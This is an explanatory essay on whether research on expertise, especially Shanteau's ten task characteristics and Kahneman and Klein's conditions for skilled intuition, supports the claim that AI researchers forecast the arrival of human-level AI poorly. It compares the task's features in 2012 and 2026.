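# Shanteau's conditions for expert competence and the reliability of AI timeline forecasts

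## The question and the argument in outline

A timeline forecast is a prediction of when human-level AI, a machine that matches human cognitive performance, will arrive. Some forecasters name a single year, while others give a probability distribution over years, such as a 10% chance by one date and a 50% chance by a later one. Computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have published such forecasts since the 1950s.

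In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed features of a task that determine whether experienced professionals become good at it. Twenty years later, researchers at two institutes that studied the risks of advanced AI applied his list to timeline forecasts. They concluded that AI researchers, however skilled at building AI systems, are probably poor at predicting when AI will reach human level. If they were right, surveys of AI researchers deserve less trust than their size suggests.

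Those surveys have become large. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey that asked 2,778 researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task. Their combined answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Katja Grace leads AI Impacts, a research project that has run the survey since 2016. The newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, reports answers from December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the respondents put the 50% year at 2042, compared with 2061 in the first round eight years earlier.

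### Why people ask AI researchers

In a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser showed why the arrival date of smarter-than-human AI matters. In an online conversation in 2009, the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected such AI within one to ten decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that it was possible but thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate. Anyone who agrees with Yudkowsky has reason to start working immediately on making the outcome good, while anyone confident in Aaronson's estimate can work on other problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, lists the people who now face the question in practice: officials setting national policy, investors allocating capital and laboratory leaders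 planning research.

No experiment can settle when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody has built it yet. This is why Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, called reliance on experts "nearly unavoidable", even though they went on to doubt them. A forecaster can try to avoid opinion by extrapolating a trend, such as the growth of computing power known as Moore's law, but this still requires expert judgment about how much computing power human-level AI would take and whether computing power is what matters.

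Muehlhauser compared the hope of forecasting AI's arrival to astronomers' predictions of eclipses centuries ahead. Technology is messier, but perhaps AI researchers could at least give a range of years. Research on expertise offered a way to check that hope before AI arrived.

### Where the argument comes from

Stuart Armstrong worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at the University of Oxford. Kaj Sotala worked at MIRI, which was still called the Singularity Institute in 2012. The University of West Bohemia in Pilsen published their paper in the proceedings of the Beyond AI conference. The paper combined the psychology of expertise with a database of past predictions that two of Sotala's colleagues at MIRI had collected.

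Muehlhauser repeated the argument in his essay the following year and cited the same psychological studies. He also quoted a blunter version, in which he and Anna Salamon had written that anyone's gut feeling about the date is probably wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014), published in the *Journal of Experimental and Theoretical Artificial Intelligence*, gave the fullest statement. It summarised the earlier results and added case studies of five well-known predictions.

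These three texts make the same argument. Their authors knew one another (Armstrong and Sotala thank Muehlhauser for his advice) and relied on the same psychology and the same database, so their agreement adds little to the evidence. The argument still spread. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a post for an online reading group, repeated Armstrong and Sotala's summary of what experts predict well. In 2026 Sarma and colleagues still cited the 2014 paper on the limited track record of AI forecasting, but language models drafted most of their report's prose, so the citation may be weak evidence of what specialists now think of the argument.

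### The five steps

1. **The nature of the task largely decides whether experts judge well.** Long experience brings good judgement in some kinds of work and hardly any in others. Armstrong and colleagues took from Shanteau, and from a later paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, that the task matters more than other factors.

2. **Timeline forecasting has most of the features that go with poor judgement.** Human-level AI has never existed, and a researcher who names a year decades away gets no sign in the meantime of whether the guess was good. Armstrong and Sotala found only one feature that clearly favoured the forecasters: people expect errors in such predictions and tolerate them.

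3. **So we should expect experts' dates to be poor.** This is a conclusion about the typical expert. Armstrong and Sotala allowed that a forecaster could do better by splitting the problem into parts, building a model or making interim predictions that events soon test.

4. **Past predictions confirm this.** Among 95 published timeline forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala found dates scattered over a wide range, with experts and non-experts apparently giving much the same answers. In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues described the predictions as "little better than random guesses".

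5. **So we should widen our uncertainty and give expert dates little weight.**

The comparison with non-experts in step 4 rested on a data error. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the error to a misread spreadsheet column, and Sotala (2016) acknowledged it in a post of the same title.

Steps 1 to 3 do not depend on the database. A reader could reject all 95 predictions and still expect, on psychological grounds alone, that researchers would be bad at forecasting AI timelines. Whether the old predictions were poor likewise does not depend on what Shanteau's list implies. But step 3 only yields an expectation, and good evidence that AI researchers had forecast well would count against it.

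Step 5 contains two pieces of advice, and the texts differ in how strongly they criticize the forecasts. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala saw strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any timeline forecast. Two years later, with Ó hÉigeartaigh, they went further and wrote that such forecasts in general contain "little useful information". A reader who only widens the uncertainty can keep 2047 as the middle of the distribution and spread the probability further on both sides, but discarding the experts' date means finding another middle. Armstrong and Sotala did not think laypeople could supply one. They wrote that every problem with expert opinion also applies to non-experts, whom there was no reason to trust in the first place.

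Muehlhauser put numbers on his advice. He thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, and equally unreasonable to be 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. So a forecaster should give more than a 30% chance to AI taking longer than 30 years, and more than a 30% chance to it arriving within 100. These limits rule out confident forecasts of early or late arrival but allow almost any forecast in between. For example, a forecaster could satisfy both with a median of 25 years or 150 years.

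### Inaccurate, no better than laypeople, or overconfident

Writers on this subject easily confuse three claims about experts: that their forecast dates are inaccurate, that those dates are no better than a layperson's, and that the experts are too confident in them. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false, and each requires different evidence.

Expert forecasts are inaccurate if their dates are far from the true one. For human-level AI, nobody can measure that error yet, except for forecasts whose year has already passed. Disagreement between experts is still evidence of inaccuracy. Armstrong and Sotala found that gaps of 50 years between expert predictions were common, and when two dates are 50 years apart, at least one must be wrong by 25 years or more. Many experts must therefore have been far from the true date, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones, or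 whether the middle of the group was close.

Shanteau's list alone cannot establish that experts do no better than laypeople, because a task can be too hard for anyone to do well while people who know the field still do somewhat better than others. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. AI experts had expected too little progress, but the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events) had done worse. Only the heads of AI companies may have done better than the experts, as Todd judged their forecasts only slightly too optimistic. However, success at these near-term forecasts may not carry over to predicting a date decades away.

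We also cannot judge the groups' relative skill from their forecasts before the outcomes are known. In its spring 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. When the Institute asked how long a task AI would manage at that success rate by the end of 2026, all three groups' answers fell between 3 and 3.5 hours. We cannot infer who is right from the wide gap on the first question, or that experts know nothing extra from the narrow gap on the second.

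Armstrong and Sotala conceded that the similarity between expert and lay predictions in their data did not rule out that the experts were more accurate. Laypeople may also repeat what experts have told them. A reader raised that possibility in 2012 in the comments on *How We’re Predicting AI — or Failing to*, the post that announced the paper on the forum LessWrong. If it is true, we should expect the two groups to agree even when the experts have real insight.

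Overconfidence is a form of poor calibration, which is a mismatch between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. Suppose a researcher gives each of ten milestones an 80% chance. If eight happen, she is well calibrated. If only five happen, she looks overconfident, and we should treat her next "80%" as closer to even odds. (If the milestones are independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would score that low by chance only about 3% of the time.) Now suppose a colleague gave each of the same ten milestones a 50% chance. With five successes he is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts didn't distinguish the milestones that happened from those that didn't. A forecaster can therefore be well calibrated while knowing very little, or while giving dates that turn out decades wrong, provided the stated range was wide enough.

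This makes overconfidence hard to demonstrate for timeline forecasts. Human-level AI will arrive at most once, and neither outcome would prove or refute a forecast that gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Measuring calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. In his MIRI essay, Muehlhauser relayed a remedy from the forecasting researchers Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock, which is to make a habit of giving numerical estimates so that others can score them over long periods.

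Armstrong and colleagues nonetheless concluded in their 2014 paper that all the predictors they had examined were overconfident. They based this on five case studies, only some of which concerned dates. One case study covered the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book of predictions. Nine volunteers rated his forecasts for 2009, and 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". Armstrong and colleagues thought this impressive for such specific predictions. Investigations Kurzweil commissioned himself scored him at 102 out of 108, or 127 out of 147. The gap is good evidence that he overrated his record, but weaker evidence about his calibration, because he gave no probabilities to compare with the results.

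## When experts are competent: Shanteau's ten task characteristics

By the early 1990s, two groups of researchers in psychology had studied experts for decades and reached opposite conclusions about them. The first step of the argument, that the nature of the task largely determines whether experts judge well, began as an explanation for this disagreement.

Decision researchers had found experts' judgement flawed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, trace this view to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing forecasts by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the clinicians' information. Cognitive scientists, however, had found experts impressive. Adriaan de Groot's research on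 chess showed that grandmasters usually spot the most promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often don't consider the best moves at all.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that decision researchers and cognitive scientists were both right about the experts they had studied. Decision researchers had mostly examined people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Cognitive scientists had concentrated on fields such as physics, where the material stays the same while the expert works on it. Shanteau argued that neither group had paid enough attention to the task itself. Devine (1993) made much the same complaint in a psychology master's thesis, *Expertise and Intra-Task Variation in Decision-Making*.

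Shanteau proposed an alternative, the Theory of Expert Competence, in which competence depends on sufficient knowledge of the field, the psychological traits associated with experts, the cognitive skills needed for tough decisions, appropriate decision strategies, and a task with suitable characteristics. The first four belong to the person, so a professional who has all four can still judge badly if the task is unsuitable.

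### The ten characteristics

Shanteau described tasks using ten pairs of opposite characteristics. The examples in the table illustrate each pair and do not come from his paper.

| Goes with good performance | Goes with poor performance | Example of the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | Changing stimuli | A grain sample stays the same during an inspection. A share price moves while the broker is still deciding. |
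| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | A soil judge classifies earth. A court judge guesses whether a defendant will offend again. |
| Experts agree on the stimuli | Experts disagree on the stimuli | Accountants agree on what an unpaid invoice is. Two psychiatrists may disagree on whether a remark is a symptom. |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | Astronomers can calculate the next eclipse. Nobody can calculate next year's best-performing share. |
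| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | People forgive a photo interpreter who misreads a blurred image. They do not forgive a court that jails an innocent person. |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | A livestock judge sees hundreds of similar animals. An intelligence analyst may face a crisis with no close precedent. |
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | A test pilot quickly learns how the aircraft responds. An admissions officer never learns how rejected applicants would have done. |
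| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | A laboratory can measure the clay in a soil sample. No instrument measures a job candidate's leadership. |
| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | An accountant can check a balance sheet line by line. An interviewer's overall impression of a person is harder to take apart. |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | An insurance analyst has mortality tables. An analyst judging a foreign leader's intentions has nothing comparable. |

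Most of these characteristics affect how easily a person can learn from experience or check an answer before giving it, but the value of tolerating errors is less obvious. One plausible reason it helps is that people who fear blame start trying to avoid it, which makes them less accurate. Bolger (1995), in *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering*, gives the example of doctors who practise defensively to avoid lawsuits and so are likely to diagnose and treat too much. He thought such professional pressures could even make experts worse than non-experts.

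According to Kahneman and Klein's summary, Shanteau found evidence of real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did well at some activities and badly at others.

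Shanteau defined experts by reputation, as people "recognized within their profession" as able to perform at the highest level, so he could call someone an expert who performs poorly. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, use a stricter definition, which requires reproducibly superior performance. They point out that an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently about the stars without predicting anything. By their definition, a stockbroker who picks shares no better than a novice is not an expert at picking shares, whatever colleagues think. AI researchers selected for a survey by their publications are likewise experts in Shanteau's sense, but whether they are also experts at forecasting remains to be shown.

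### Valid cues and the chance to learn them

Kahneman and Klein came from the two opposed traditions. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the errors of intuition. Klein had studied fireground commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out and then acted on it, often successfully. Kahneman and Klein mostly agreed about when to trust a professional's intuition, though they had expected to disagree.

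They started from Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings stored information to mind, and that information supplies the answer. Such an answer is skilled only if two conditions hold.

The environment must first contain valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Kahneman and Klein call this the validity of the environment. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, could detect infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. By contrast, public information doesn't reliably predict a company's share price. If it did, traders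 would already have acted on it and the price would have moved.

A valid environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but the cards and betting contain information, and players who learn to read it make better bets on average.

The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn the cues through prolonged practice and quick, clear feedback. The amount of practice needed varies widely. One estimate for chess masters is 10,000 hours, whereas a small child needs far less to learn to tell dogs from cats. Firefighters may not meet this condition when they enter a burning skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding around its steel. Even if there are valid signs that the building will collapse, the firefighters have never had the chance to learn them.

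People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked". His best example was an early twentieth-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, without washing his hands between patients. Many of the patients then fell ill, which presumably made him more confident in his hunches.

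Kahneman and Klein treat both conditions as necessary for skilled intuition, and they add that people with enough talent will eventually develop skill if they have valid cues and good feedback. Their own example of baseball scouts suggests that meeting the two conditions may not be enough. The scouts had ample opportunity to learn which players would succeed, but they often neglected important variables and paid too much attention to a player's appearance. This makes little difference to the case against timeline forecasts, which depends only on the claim that skill cannot develop where the conditions fail.

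Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that Shanteau's list already included the predictability of outcomes, the amount of experience and the quality of feedback. The two accounts may still lead to different conclusions about the same task. A reader who simply counts Shanteau's characteristics will let static material and good decision aids make up for a lack of predictability. For Kahneman and Klein, nothing can make up for it, at least when the judgement is intuitive. Their conditions may not apply to a forecaster who calculates the answer step by step.

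### Tetlock's political forecasters

The case in Kahneman and Klein's paper closest to AI timelines is Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of experts' long-range forecasts of strategic and economic events. They report that after fifteen years of work, Tetlock found that highly educated and experienced specialists were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasting.

Kahneman and Klein blamed the environment for this. They argued that large historical developments are so complex that forecasting them is "simply impossible". They asked the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have gone differently, but nobody could have said how. They concluded that long-term political forecasting, like predicting the prices of individual stocks, takes place in an environment with roughly zero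 validity.

This conclusion goes further than the evidence does. The experts' extra knowledge did not help them outperform newspaper readers, but the events may still have been predictable from valid cues that the experts never had a chance to learn. Kahneman and Klein suggest something like this elsewhere in the same paper, where they write that intelligence analysts may get ample feedback on short-term judgements, while feedback on their long-term failures is delayed, sparse and ambiguous. The thought experiment doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that some large events depend on accidents nobody could foresee, but others do not. A demographer, for example, can say a good deal about how many sixty-year-olds a country will have in thirty years, since those people are already thirty.

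Statistical formulas can be used to tell an environment with no valid cues from one with weak cues. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human judgement with such formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies, humans in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. The formulas were often wrong too in these noisy settings, but they detected weak cues and applied them consistently.

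Clinicians find it difficult to be this consistent. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to decide from personality tests whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The clinicians evidently knew something useful but applied it inconsistently. An environment in which a formula beats chance has some validity, even if the professionals who work there do badly.

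For AI timelines, the two explanations of Tetlock's result have different implications. If no valid cues to the date exist, no method can predict it well, and the only justified forecast is a very wide distribution. If cues exist but AI researchers have lacked the feedback to learn them, a good model or a better-trained forecaster might beat the researchers.

### Skill at some tasks and none at others

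Kahneman and Klein called the mixed record of nurses, physicians and auditors "fractionated expertise" and thought most professions share it. Auditors who are good at handling hard data such as unpaid accounts may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will succeed commercially but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Weather forecasters predict ordinary temperature and rainfall better than they predict hail.

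Experiments suggest that the boundaries of expertise can be very tight. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed chess players a board and then asked them to recall it. Masters remembered the pieces better than novices did when the position came from a real game, but had no advantage when the pieces were placed at random. In *A Sharp Test of the Portability of Expertise*, Green, Rao and Rothschild (2016) gave experts a task with the same logical structure as one they were good at, but without the familiar setting. The experts did much worse. The researchers inferred that the experts had been relying more on rules of thumb tied to familiar cues than on an understanding of the underlying problem.

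Even a change in how information is presented can make experts less accurate. In a medical study that Larrick and Feiler recount, doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from a written list of the features visible in it, or from the list followed by the photograph. Junior doctors were more accurate when they read the list before seeing the picture, probably because it drew their attention to things they would have missed. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list than when they could look at the skin in their usual way.

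Fractionated expertise also helps to explain overconfidence. A professional who has earned confidence at one task can carry it over to a neighbouring task without noticing, because a baseless intuition feels the same as a skilled one. Kahneman experienced this as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, when he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he got to know each candidate and could tell how well they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt this way when he met the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

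Klein's experts seemed less prone to overstepping their competence. Weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists, for example, typically refuse to give judgements outside their own area. Kahneman and Klein suggest that these people learn the limits of their competence from standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. If so, the professionals most likely to overstep are those who never face consequences for it. We therefore cannot treat an AI researcher's willingness to name a year as a sign that the researcher can forecast it accurately.

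### Where the list is weak

Shanteau drew his ten characteristics from published findings about professions, looking for features that separated the good performers from the poor ones. He did not derive them from a theory and then test them on new professions. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 combinations, and Kahneman and Klein name only 21 professions from his lists. With so many features and so few cases, some features will correlate with good performance by chance, and others will do so because they accompany a feature that matters. Repetitive work, for instance, usually brings more feedback, so a comparison of professions can't easily show which of the two produces the skill.

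The list also doesn't weight the characteristics, so it is unclear how to classify a task that scores well on some and badly on others. Fires, for example, change by the minute, but experienced commanders judge them well. Chess has a fixed board and clear results, but players must also anticipate an opponent's decisions.

Some professions do not clearly belong where the lists put them. Soil judges count among the competent, and they work with static material that a laboratory can analyse. But Bolger cites a 1984 study, co-written by Shanteau, in which expert soil judges relied on materials irrelevant to the distinctions they were trying to make. He suggests that those materials may matter in other common soil tasks, or that the judges considered them out of habit. Insurance analysts are also listed as good performers, but Bolger uses life insurance underwriting as his example of work without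 usable feedback, because most claims arrive many years after the decision. Analysts and underwriters may do quite different jobs, in which case the name of a profession is a crude guide to the task.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers had measured different professions against different standards. Kahneman and Klein explain that decision researchers compare experts with the best available formula, while researchers in Klein's tradition compare them with the most successful people in the same field. An experienced clinician can outperform every novice and still do worse than the formula. Part of the contrast between Shanteau's two lists may therefore come from the choice of standard.

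Bolger added that many studies of experts used very small samples, chose people for their status, or set them tasks outside their real competence. Any of these faults could make a skilled profession look unskilled, but he doubted that they explained all the poor results. A 1989 review of more than fifty comparisons in clinical psychology found that training improved accuracy considerably but later experience added almost nothing. Graduate students did as well as psychologists who had practised for years. Bolger took this as a sign that performance has a low ceiling, with little more to learn after training.

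### Direct tests

Weather forecasting allows a test within a single profession, which avoids many of the problems of comparing physicists with psychiatrists. Stewart, Roebber and Bosart (1997), in *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment*, analysed the accuracy of human forecasts of temperature and precipitation. The forecasters were highly accurate and agreed closely. They beat an operational forecasting model and did about as well as a linear regression, the kind of simple formula that had outperformed clinicians in Meehl's work.

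Their comparison of the two tasks supports Shanteau more directly. Temperature and precipitation forecasts differed because the tasks differed, and the tasks differed much more than the forecasters did. A task's predictability was an excellent indicator of how accurately people forecast it, and knowing the task was more useful for judging a forecast's likely accuracy than knowing the forecaster.

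The result also shows why the characteristics on the list need weights. The atmosphere is always changing, so forecasters work with the dynamic material that Shanteau associated with poor performance. Good information and guidance from a computer model evidently outweighed that drawback. But the study covers two tasks that forecasters do well, in one profession, so it is weaker evidence of what happens when most of the favourable characteristics are missing.

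Spence and Brucks (1997), in *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments*, deliberately varied the task to explain why so many studies had found experts little better than novices. They proposed that experts' advantage depends on how much structure a problem has at the start, and they expected it to be largest on moderately structured problems and smaller at both extremes. If a problem is fully structured, an accountant and a student who apply the same formula to the same figures will get the same answer. If it has almost no structure, the expert's experience may not help.

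In Spence and Brucks's experiment, experts and novices solved a complex, moderately ill-structured problem. The experts consulted less information but chose more telling information, and they judged non-numerical information more consistently. Their answers were more accurate than the novices' and closer to one another. When Spence and Brucks gave the problem more structure, the experts' advantage shrank, as they had predicted. In their abstract, they report no matching result for a less structured problem, the case that matters more for judgements about the distant future.

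This finding is another reason not to infer from Shanteau's list that experts do no better than laypeople. Everybody may answer better when a task can be broken into parts and has good decision aids, which may shrink the experts' lead, while a harder task may lower everybody's accuracy and widen the gap.

Competent experts can still be poorly calibrated. In Spence's *Problem-problem solver characteristics affecting the calibration of judgments*, experts and novices gave a best estimate and a range around it for a complex real-world problem. The experts' best estimates were more accurate, but not by enough to justify their narrower ranges. Larrick and Feiler report a similar weakness in people generally, who are typically right only about 70% of the time when they say they are 90% confident. On tasks like Spence's, then, it makes more sense to widen the experts' range than to discard their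 best estimate.

### The circularity objection

Some of Shanteau's characteristics may be results of expertise as much as causes of it. People who understand their subject invent measuring instruments, write checklists and work out how to divide problems into parts. The computer guidance that helps weather forecasters exists because earlier scientists learned enough about the atmosphere to build it. Shanteau allowed that tasks move from the unfavourable column to the favourable one as a field improves. The rule that experts do well where decision aids are common therefore partly means that they do well where earlier experts did. Agreement among experts is even harder to treat as an independent cause, because shared skill helps produce it.

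The objection does not apply to predictability if researchers can measure predictability without looking at how experts perform. A regression on past weather shows how well the available information predicts tomorrow's temperature, whether or not any human forecaster uses that information. An event that has never happened has no past cases for such a regression, so anyone who calls it unpredictable is again relying on judgement.

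The objection weakens the list as an explanation of why some professions became skilled, but it weakens the list much less as a warning. If a field today has no feedback, no objective checks and no decision aids, its members are unlikely to be good judges, whether the subject itself prevents skill or the field is young. The warning can go out of date, however, because a field that starts to score its predictions and build models may develop competence that its earlier record did not indicate. A 2012 verdict on AI forecasting therefore needs checking against how people forecast AI now.

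### Later reviews

Psychologists have largely accepted Shanteau's central claim. Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify. They cite Shanteau, Hogarth, and Kahneman and Klein as its sources. These sources are not fully independent, because Kahneman and Klein drew on Shanteau's review and Hogarth's work, and thanked both for comments on drafts.

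Later authors tend to shorten the list. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, attribute low competence in some professions to outcomes that are hard to measure, poor feedback on performance, and a lack of accurate assessment tools or decision aids. They think these differences between fields help explain why people with expert knowledge who decide quickly do not always decide better. They also think advice on improving a profession should take account of its current level of competence, which assumes that some unfavourable characteristics can change.

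Shanteau's later work moved from whole professions towards particular tasks. In *Expertise of Court Judges*, Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010) argued that researchers should study the specific tasks that experts in a given field carry out, rather than assess experts by general characteristics that apply across all fields. Shanteau had listed court judges among the poor performers in 1992, but a single grade for the profession hides the difference between ruling on evidence and predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend.

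Shanteau's table contrasts repetitive tasks with unique ones but gives no rule for telling them apart. In *Context Matters in Expert Performance*, Robinson and colleagues (2022) criticise a method that Shanteau later developed with David Weiss, which judges experts partly by their consistency across a controlled set of cases. They accept that the method can work in a laboratory, but object that it has no theory of how similar two problems are in real conditions, where both content and context vary. The same objection applies to Shanteau's table. Every fire and every patient is unique in some respects, and we call the work repetitive because we have decided that the differences matter less than the similarities. The arrival of human-level AI can likewise be described as a unique event or as one more technological milestone.

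## How forecasting the arrival of human-level AI compares with the list

Armstrong and Sotala reproduced all ten of Shanteau's pairs but did not work through them for AI. They thought a "brief glance" at the table was enough to expect poor timeline forecasts. They weighed the one clear advantage, tolerance of errors, mainly against the lack of feedback, which leaves most AI researchers with only "untested impressions" to go on. They left at least one pair open, asking whether a prediction about human-level AI is about a thing or about behaviour. In his MIRI essay, Muehlhauser added that the material keeps changing. Armstrong and colleagues reprinted the table in 2014 and said some of it did not apply directly, but did not specify which parts.

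Together these writers explicitly judged only three of the ten pairs. If feedback matters as much as Kahneman and Klein believed, the lack of it may be enough to make timeline forecasts unreliable. But Armstrong and Sotala also claimed that these forecasts have "all the hallmarks" of tasks that experts do badly, and we can't accept that without checking the other seven pairs.

### Building AI, predicting scores and naming a date

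Shanteau's list applies to tasks, and an AI researcher may take on at least three that are easy to confuse.

Building AI systems meets almost all of Shanteau's conditions for expert competence. A researcher changes a training method, runs an experiment and sees within hours or weeks whether the system improved. She may do this hundreds of times in a career.

Another task is predicting next year's score on an existing benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for AI. This is harder, but she knows the past scores and will learn the answer within a year. A third task is predicting when human-level AI will arrive. There are no past cases to learn from, and she may retire before the answer is known.

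Because expertise is fractionated, skill at building AI systems doesn't guarantee skill at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. The 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, illustrates this. Its four organisers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Nathaniel Rochester, who designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. They proposed that ten men work for two months on machines that would use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues praised the proposal for dividing the problem well, but judged in 2014 that nobody had yet fully achieved any of its aims. They thought the organisers must have had direct feedback about what computers could do, though this feedback came from working with computers rather than from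 forecasting AI progress. They suspected that the organisers had solved many hard problems by building simple models and assumed that the same approach would work for language and abstraction.

Some knowledge from training AI systems probably carries over to forecasting. People who train these systems know which methods have stopped producing improvements and what their employers plan to build next. This should help them predict the next year or two, but it is less useful for later dates.

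### Eight characteristics, in 2012 and in 2026

The verdicts below are for the task of dating human-level AI. They cover every pair except feedback and decomposability.

| Favourable characteristic | 2012 | 2026 | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static stimuli | No | No | The field changes while the forecaster is judging it, and tests of AI systems now go out of date within months. |
| Decisions about things | Unclear | Mostly no | The machine is a thing, but the date depends on what companies and governments choose to do. |
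| Experts agree on the stimuli | No | Partly | Researchers had no accepted measure of overall progress in 2012. They now share several but dispute what these mean. |
| More predictable problems | No | Partly | Some measures of AI ability have risen steadily for years. Nobody knows what level on them would be human-level. |
| Some errors expected | Yes | Yes | Nobody demands an exact date for an event that may be decades away. |
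| Repetitive tasks | No | No | Companies release new models every few months, but human-level AI will arrive for the first time only once. |
| Objective analysis available | Hardly | Partly | In 2012 forecasters could measure hardware but not general ability. Computers can now score answers in coding and mathematics, but not the choice of a research direction. |
| Decision aids common | No | Partly | Forecasters had hardware trends and a few simple models in 2012. They now have public data on many AI systems and more detailed models, but nobody can yet check those models against the event itself. |

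Whether the judgement is about a thing or about behaviour depends on what could change the date. Muehlhauser's MIRI essay listed eight possible disruptions. Some were technical, such as the end of Moore's law. Others were human choices, since people might decide that building such machines is unwise, or governments might race to build them first. Both kinds of choice are now under discussion. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in 2026 for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Even a researcher who understood neural networks perfectly could be unable to predict which side will prevail.

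Experts also disagree about what the available evidence means. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that employees in informal polls thought the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

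Tolerance of errors, the one clear advantage, may help less than it seems to. A forecaster who predicts a date after his own retirement has little blame to fear in any case, and little reason to be careful. Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation for predicted dates 15 to 25 years away, that such dates are close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but too distant to embarrass him during his career.

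The task looked bad on nearly every row in 2012 and looks mixed in 2026, but the rows don't matter equally. The weather study by Stewart and his co-authors showed that forecasters can do well on a changing subject if it is predictable, so how far the task has improved since 2012 depends mostly on whether AI progress has become predictable.

### Grind and insight

Armstrong and Sotala argued that how predictable a goal is depends on the kind of work that remains. Some goals need only "grind", meaning enough effort and money spent on a problem people know how to attack, while others need "insight", meaning a new idea. Many goals need some of each, and in 2014 Armstrong and colleagues described the distinction as a matter of degree.

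People forecast grind fairly well. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take if they are not directly involved in it. Announced release dates for video games are often too optimistic but rarely absurd, even though making the games involves a good deal of creative work. The extreme example is the steady exponential growth of Moore's law. No single engineer's progress is that regular, but the efforts of thousands average out. Armstrong and Sotala also asked whether the law would have held if history had gone differently, and concluded that it depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe.

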